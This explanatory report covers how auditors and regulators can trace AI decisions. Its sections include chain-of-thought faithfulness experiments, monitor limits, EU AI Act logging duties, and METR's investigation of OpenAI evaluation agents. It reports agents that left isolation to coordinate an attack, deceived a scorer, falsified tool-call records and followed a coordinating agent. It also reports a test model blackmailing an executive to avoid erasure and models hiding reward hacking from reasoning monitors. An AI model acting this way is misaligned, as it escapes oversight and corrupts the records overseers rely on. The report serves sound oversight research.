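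A hint test evaluates the chain of thought as a whole. To find which sentences matter, researchers can restart the model partway through its reasoning, much as an auditor replays a pipeline from a chosen step. Earlier work, such as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), altered the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) instead let the model write its own replacement text.

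They used a 14-billion-parameter model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average of 144 sentences. They ran the model 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. The importance of sentence Sᵢ is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

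Here A is the answer when Sᵢ stays, and A′ is the answer when the model writes another sentence, Tᵢ, in its place. The sign ≉ requires Tᵢ to differ in meaning from Sᵢ, because a paraphrase would not show whether the meaning of Sᵢ affects the answer. D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical.

Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations had smaller effects, but they ranked highest when Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. The two results are compatible because a calculation changes what the model could answer at that moment, but once the model has made a plan, it will probably do the calculation anyway.

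The resampling results were checked by blocking the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measuring the effect on later sentences. The two sets of results correlated at only 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences close together. The two methods measure somewhat different things, but the agreement is still modest, so an auditor shouldn't treat either ranking as exact.

### Stated reasons and silent nudges

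Models often repeat themselves, so an idea deleted from the reasoning can return a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They applied this to a well-known test in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to erase it and is having an affair. In some runs the assistant blackmails him, and it may write in its chain of thought that its survival comes first.

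On four models, it took about one to four attempts to remove statements about self-preservation, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Plans to use the affair as leverage had more effect. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that self-preservation plays no part, since it could operate without appearing in the text. But the result shows that a model can state a striking reason that has little effect on its choice. If o4 wrote that a senior manager deserves some latitude, an auditor would still need reruns to know whether that sentence affected the outcome.

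They also studied the opposite case, in which a hint affects the answer but never appears in the reasoning. They chose 40 questions where a professor's supposed opinion made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

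The rise was usually gradual. No single sentence contained the bias, and an unhinted model didn't immediately reject the reasoning. The word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, was 30% less common in hinted reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this pattern "nudged reasoning". The influence passed through the chain of thought, so a test only for a direct effect of the prompt on the answer would have missed it.

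Their study of job applications is the closest of these experiments to the hotel claim. The model Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names and email addresses suggesting a different sex and ethnicity. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version and grouped similar sentences. Some sentences, such as those calling the candidate overqualified, pushed the model towards refusal. Differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a White man. (That figure comes from a regression on eight résumés, and the effect was statistically significant for five.)

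Any one of those chains of thought reads like an ordinary discussion of qualifications, and the bias is visible only across hundreds of them. An auditor of the hotel pipeline could make the same kind of comparison by running o4 repeatedly with a manager's file and with a trainee's, then comparing how often the reasoning mentions the missing itemised receipt.

The replacement sentence also has to be one the model could plausibly have written. In the blackmail test, handwritten objections had little effect, while objections drawn from the model's own resampled text sometimes eliminated the blackmail. This is another reason to be cautious about Khanzadeh's result, which relied on planted contradictions.

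### Steps that matter and steps that only look important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can tell from the text which steps matter. They measure a step's importance by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original answer from the text so far, s. Q(s, a) is that probability after the model adds step a, and the step's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark left the probability unchanged. The second led the model to a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

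They estimated these probabilities by running small Qwen3 models 50 times from each step. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test set qualified.

Language models that read the reasoning were poor at finding those steps. The best untrained judge scored about one-ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Training helped mostly with wrong answers. When trained judges picked the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, they were right 55–60% of the time for wrong answers, where about 61% was achievable, but only 8–16% of the time for correct answers, where about 72% was achievable. Du and colleagues didn't test human readers, but an auditor who highlights the "decisive" sentence in o4's reasoning will probably be wrong quite often.

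The other 98% of steps may still be useful. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a model always evaluates correctly. Each step of the working may be necessary, yet none has any advantage, because the model was always going to write it. For the same reason, one of their conclusions seems too strong. Turning on Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode raised the share of responses with a better-than-even chance of success at the first step from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it starts writing. But V(s) is the chance of success if the model goes on to write its reasoning, so a high value at the first step doesn't show that the model could succeed without that reasoning.

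*Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) describes a study of "decorative thinking", a term used by Zhao and colleagues (not the Zhao of GRADE). They changed reasoning steps and resampled, and found that only a small fraction of the steps had a meaningful effect on the outcome.

Chang's own method, published in February 2026, needs only one piece of reasoning and no new continuations. It works in three stages:

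1. Find up to eight pivots, which are points where the model was unsure of the next token or its predictions were shifting.
2. At each pivot, block the model's attention to one earlier chunk of 16 tokens and recalculate the probabilities of the next token.
3. Score the chunk by how far it had pushed those probabilities in the direction that the reasoning actually took.

The total for chunk i is

DRTC(i) = Σₖ uₖ wₖᵢ δₖᵢ

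where uₖ is the weight of pivot k, wₖᵢ reflects whether the chunk mattered at that pivot, and δₖᵢ is the size and direction of the push. On 24 mathematics problems and four small models, the top 5% of chunks had 23–28% of the total influence. That is about five times an even share, though the other 95% still had roughly three-quarters of it. In a larger test, the chosen pivots showed stronger effects than random positions on 355 of 500 problems.

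A high score means that the chunk affected the next token at a few points where the model was uncertain. This effect may not be enough to change the answer, for example from an approval to a refusal. The method would be most useful for choosing which sentences to resample.

### Attribution graphs

With access to a model's weights, researchers can also study its calculations. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using attribution graphs. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from features that each respond to something fairly recognisable, such as a particular number or topic. For a given prompt, they estimated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next token. An arrow in the graph represents one of these estimated contributions, unlike an arrow in a dependency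 record.

In one example, a user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and mentioned having worked it out as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and got 4. The graph showed that the model had started from the user's 4, anticipated multiplying by 5, and worked backwards to a cosine that would fit, although its written steps present the 0.8 as a premise. A reader could suspect this from the response alone, but the graph gives direct evidence of it.

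The technique has serious limits. The graph describes the substitute model, which doesn't match the original perfectly, so researchers check their conclusions by suppressing features in the original. The graph also takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, without explaining why. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the technique gave useful insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph can explain one suspicious number quite well, but a slight leniency towards senior managers, spread over a page of reasoning, would be much harder to trace.

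### When the test changes the mechanism

A further risk with all interventions is that the model may not follow the altered text. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) tested the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on 256 written-out sums of two three-digit numbers. They altered one number partway through, for example changing "511 + 30" to "611 + 30". A model that relies on its written steps should then write 641, but GPT-OSS-20B followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. When they altered the final total, which the model only had to copy, it gave the original answer about half the time.

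This could mean that the model often ignores its own written steps, or the edit itself might have led the model to detect the error and stop relying on the altered number. When allowed to continue freely after such an edit, the model explicitly corrected the mistake in 44 of 60 cases.

To separate these explanations, they recorded the model's attention patterns on other, unaltered sums and imposed them on the altered ones. On one of the addition steps, the model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was not fixed and 14.7% when the patterns came from other altered sums. The edit itself seems to have switched the model to a different way of reaching the answer.

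So the original sentence may have mattered even if a planted change has no effect. Forcing an attention pattern on a model could also cause the opposite error, by creating a dependence that isn't normally there. The experiment covers one easy task, and most other steps showed a weaker effect. The first error is a much greater risk when an auditor rewrites a sentence in the middle of o4's reasoning than when they remove the staff file from its prompt, because removing the file needn't leave a contradiction for the model to detect.

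### Google's training accident

Training can also change how much a chain of thought reveals. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of training any production model.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results, which show that the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning could therefore have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions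 stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

These figures measure different things, but a rough calculation helps to compare them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at first, it took 126 by the end. It left about 11 of the first 100 unmentioned and about 46 of the 126, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% decline would then have come from saying less about each shortcut, or from dropping remarks that didn't accompany one.

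A model can leave out what influenced its answer even when training did not penalise its reasoning. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, which Young summarises, models rewarded only for the final result learned to exploit hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An auditor of the hotel claim therefore needs to know something about how the developer trained the model, and no record of the pipeline contains that information.

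### What outsiders receive

Most of this research uses models with public weights and readable reasoning. Companies that buy access to the strongest commercial models usually get much less. As described earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI return at most a readable summary and encrypted content. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, describes a similar arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which developers could read a summary but got the raw reasoning only as an encrypted "thought signature" when the model called a function.

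In another thread on that forum, *Massive Regression*, a developer recalled often seeing in the raw reasoning that a model had misunderstood a requirement or failed to process a document. Mistakes like these matter to an auditor as much as bias does. If o4 failed to process the page about itemised receipts, its full reasoning might show this, but a short summary could easily omit it.

A summary also adds a second model's selection to the first's. If it doesn't mention rank, the auditor can't tell whether the reasoning or the summary left it out. An encrypted block shows that the harness sent some reasoning back to the provider, but not what the reasoning was. The next call may not have received the block, because the provider can drop blocks from earlier turns. The harness's log would then contain a block that never reached the model, and a dependency record based on that log would have an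 incorrect arrow.

An outsider can't resample a single sentence without the raw text, and attribution graphs also require the weights, so only the provider can run either analysis on its closed models. An outsider can still change the inputs to o4 and count approvals, since that test needs only the decisions.

### Explanation or evidence

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) argues that a plausible chain of thought doesn't explain how a model reached its answer unless separate evidence shows that it matches the model's computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) is more hopeful. It argues that a model has to write down part of its reasoning when a task is too hard for its internal computation alone, which gives overseers a chance to catch bad intentions. Sydney Von Arx of METR, which evaluates AI models, also argued in 2025 that written reasoning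 tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because a model's written reasoning can be useful evidence without being an explanation. They differ more on how much an overseer should rely on it. Hint tests are a difficult test for the optimistic view, because a model can follow a professor's opinion without writing out any reasoning.

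The newest results partly support the optimists. Du and colleagues found that responses to the hardest mathematics problems almost always included at least one consequential step, while responses to easy problems had fewer. They also gave a small reasoning model 100 everyday moral disputes, and 58% of its responses had a consequential step. When they added a hint about which side to take, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses had such a step. The model apparently relied less on its reasoning when the hint supplied an answer.

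Korbak and colleagues worried that telling models about monitoring would make their reasoning less informative. Gema and colleagues tested this with one warning and found no general decline. But the reasoning helped a monitor only slightly in detecting that an answer had followed a user's preference. With the reasoning, the monitor scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. The reasoning added 0.01 to 0.02 to the score when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more in both settings.

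Those questions didn't require much reasoning, so the result doesn't refute Korbak and colleagues, but it suggests that their argument covers some audit questions much better than others. If o4 had to reconcile sixty receipts in four currencies, it would probably need to write down its working, and an auditor could learn a lot by checking it. But it doesn't need any working to favour a senior manager. Even when a model does need its written reasoning, a bias can affect that reasoning without being named, as the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues found shows. Finding the claimant's rank in o4's reasoning therefore gives an auditor a good lead to test, but its absence is very weak evidence that the rank didn't matter.

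## What investigators and regulators can establish from each record

Investigators and regulators usually start with a complaint, which determines the evidence they need. If an employee complains that nobody checked the travel policy, a log may settle the matter in minutes, but no log alone can settle a complaint that senior managers get easier treatment. The table uses the hotel claim and the invented replay results from earlier.

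| Question | Evidence needed | Strongest claim it allows | Commonest overclaim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did a check run? | Execution trace with its content | o1 ran before drafting began and returned a limit of 180 euros | The pipeline applied the limit correctly |
| Who or what supplied a value? | Dependency record and the exact prompts | The lookup and the standing instructions both supplied the limit to o4 | The figure in the answer came from the lookup |
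| Did a source change the decision? | Replay with the source changed, or a complete record with no path from it | At 200 euros a night, approval is about 45 points more likely with the staff file; or, if there is no path, the file's text had no effect | The file was in the prompt, so it shaped the decision |
| Was the decision justified? | The claim, the receipt and the whole policy | The claim meets every condition in the policy | The pipeline followed its procedure, so the decision was right |
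| Why did the system act? | Code for fixed rules; replay for model calls, with written reasoning as a source of leads | Certain inputs made the action more likely, and the model gave certain reasons | The reason the model gave was the real one |

Investigators can infer little about a pipeline's process from a finding about whether its conclusion was justified. Wang and colleagues note that different runs can have the same links between evidence and conclusions. One pipeline might read the policy before approving a claim, while another approves it first and then looks for a clause to cite.

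"Why did it act?" is the vaguest of these questions, so an investigator should specify what it means before collecting evidence. For the selecting code o7, the answer is in the code. For a model call, the question might be about the inputs that made the action likely, the goal the model seemed to pursue, or the training that gave it that tendency. Records of a single run rarely cover all three.

### METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents

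OpenAI had a much fuller record of the July 2026 break-in than Hugging Face did, because the agents responsible were OpenAI's own, running in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers learned from that record in six days on OpenAI's premises. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning.

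The best-supported findings come from the messages and actions. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An investigator can check an entry in such a count by finding the message and the action that posted it.

METR used this correspondence to test how complete its transcripts were. The researchers drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity. The rest was missing partly because system resets had erased pieces of transcripts.

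Other auditors could use this test wherever two pieces of software keep separate records of the same events. The test can't detect messages deleted from the board, because it samples only from the board's own record. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered that record but couldn't rule it out. Some agents had also communicated through other channels.

The 700 figure involves more judgement than the 1,200 figure because someone has to decide what counts as joining an attack. METR acknowledges that some agents may have taken part only briefly.

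METR also traced messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them, in effect building a dependency record. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had at some point received an assignment that led back to a single coordinating agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The result also doesn't show that those agents would have acted differently without the coordinator.

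### What the agents were trying to do

The findings about motive are based largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive they found. A transcript could receive more than one tag.

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the evaluation's automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
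| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI analysts had to choose one primary motive for each agent, they chose learning about the scorer for only about 60% of agents and finding solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. So it would be wrong to say that 97% of these agents attacked Hugging Face *in order to* learn about the scorer.

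METR's summary of these results says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer. METR also warns that the researchers didn't have time to inspect the classifications in detail, that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, and that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

The agents' conduct gives the explanation some independent support. They had already worked out the answers the evaluation expected, yet they spent days on projects to deceive the scorer. That fits an interest in the scorer better than a wish to steal answers. But the same conduct can fit more than one motive, and nobody tested how much each contributed.

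The agents also appear to have been wrong to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check. The belief can't justify anything the agents did, but it may well explain much of it. A researcher could test that explanation by rerunning some of the agents, telling them that nobody would read their transcripts, and comparing how many still took part.

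METR could not rerun most of the agents. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR's explanation is that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and many agents discussed this problem in their reasoning. The explanation is convincing, but it relies on what agents wrote and did, because METR couldn't rerun the same agents on solvable tasks.

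### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts METR read, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR doesn't rule out subtler forgeries, which would have been harder to notice.

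A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because these entries were false when the software wrote them. An October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* argues that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. After this incident, that seems right. An investigator can treat a trace as independent evidence only if the software that records tool calls runs somewhere the agent can't reach.

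The investigation had a similar weakness in how it analysed the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Roughly 5% of the agents involved in the incident also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR says it could not rule out that its analysing agents had misled it.

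These problems affect some findings more than others. A researcher can confirm from one entry that an agent posted a message, but checking a motive may require reading thousands of lines of terse reasoning. Claims that something never happened are even harder to confirm. METR searched for agents that thought about alerting a human and found three to six real examples. None of those agents raised the alarm, but the search could have missed a handful of others.

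### What an outside assessor needs

In July 2026, before its report on the break-in, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of this kind, covering the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how to share the findings. The agreement with OpenAI covered much of that list but left out three questions, which METR did not investigate: whether the conduct belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

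Investigators need more than the transcripts of one incident to answer some questions. They can identify a wider pattern only from transcripts of other periods. To learn whether the agents would have gone further, they have to test the model in new situations, which requires permission to run it. Questions about training require training records and probably earlier versions of the model.

OpenAI understandably restricted access to a model that had just taken part in a break-in, but an assessor doesn't need a copy of the model to test it. OpenAI could run the assessor's tests in a sealed environment and return the full transcripts. The assessor would have to trust OpenAI to run the tests as specified, but the results would still be much better evidence of influence than further reading of the old transcripts.

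Access varies widely even for the same assessor. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, evaluates Anthropic's risk assessment using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but it can't establish whether the underlying records match what the company reports.

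Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they provided less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

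Outside assessors also need companies to remain willing to let them in. METR says it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal power to demand records would have less reason to worry about this.

### Logs and explanations under the EU's AI Act

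The European Union's AI Act gives regulators and affected people some rights of this kind, mostly for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many systems, listed in Annex III, that decide on hiring, promotion, credit or public benefits. The hotel pipeline is probably not on the list, but a similar pipeline that decided promotions normally would be.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets a similar duty for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

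These articles require something close to an execution trace. They cover events, but for most systems they don't specify which inputs and outputs to keep. Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use such a log to establish what the system compared. For other systems, a provider might argue that a bare list of operations is enough, though such a list wouldn't show what limit the policy lookup returned.

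Article 86 gives a person the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act doesn't define "main elements", but they are hard to identify without some evidence of influence. Suppose a pipeline refuses someone a promotion after reading their appraisals, their absence record and a note from a former manager. That person couldn't reliably learn which one mattered from a list of these inputs or from the model's stated reasons. If replaying the pipeline without the note usually led to a promotion, the note would clearly belong in the explanation.

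Article 86 doesn't explicitly require a replay, and a deployer might satisfy it with less. However, a ruling on an older right points towards comparisons that show influence. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. Data protection law entitled her to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula alone would not be enough, and suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

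The logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't guarantee that anyone can answer a request to explain a decision. They don't require a company to keep the model in working order, and the request may come after the six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed. A deployer that buys a hosted model may have the log but no means of rerunning the decision.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The current consolidated text of Article 113 determines which date binds a particular system. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the high-risk rules, but it relies on them to classify systems as high-risk, so its practical effect is tied to theirs.

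Standards are supposed to fill in the technical detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, was still a draft in 2025, so a company that says it follows the standard should name the draft or edition it used. Following a standard creates a legal presumption that a system complies with the Act only if the standard is harmonised and the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, so publication by ISO alone would not be enough.

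### What to record first

It makes sense for a company with a limited budget to pay for the means to replay decisions, and for agreed rules for interpreting the results, before it pays for more detailed logs. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, dependence is always inferred, however detailed the log. This order assumes that the log already holds what a replay needs, starting with the exact prompts.

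Annotation rules can change a finding more than extra data would. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. More timestamps would not resolve that difference, because it comes from the criteria. Someone has to decide what counts as interest, preferably before reading the transcripts.

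Two people should then label the same sample independently, and the raw share of matching labels can flatter them. If each reader gave a tag to a random 97 transcripts out of 100, they would still agree on about 94 of them (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Readers who agreed on 96 of those 100 transcripts would score only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers often skip this step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they coded the works in their own survey without an independent second coder and report no measure of agreement.

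Good records may need less storage than one might expect. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each adds 1,000 tokens to a conversation that the harness resends in full every time. Saving every prompt in full takes about 5 million tokens, or roughly 20 megabytes of plain text. Saving each addition once, with a list of which pieces went into which prompt, takes about 100,000 tokens plus the lists. The lists also serve as a dependency record, with almost no overhead.

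Reading the records is expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI, or around $300 per transcript, though some of that went on analysing the message board and on other experiments. Logging more detail raises the cost, so a company should first have a question in mind that the detail would help answer.

Privacy is a better reason to limit logging and reruns. A log of o4's exact prompt contains a copy of the claimant's staff file, and every rerun creates another. The company can encrypt the content separately from the list of operations and give investigators the key only when they need it. It can also run its influence tests on invented claimants. That is often enough to find out whether rank matters in general, but not to reconstruct a particular disputed decision. Withholding the file from the drafting calls also keeps it out of their logs.

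Trade secrecy, by contrast, mostly limits who may read a record. OpenAI let METR read over a thousand unredacted transcripts but allowed it to publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Anthropic plans to show evaluators commercially sensitive information that it won't publish. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests. All of these arrangements depend on the company having kept the record.
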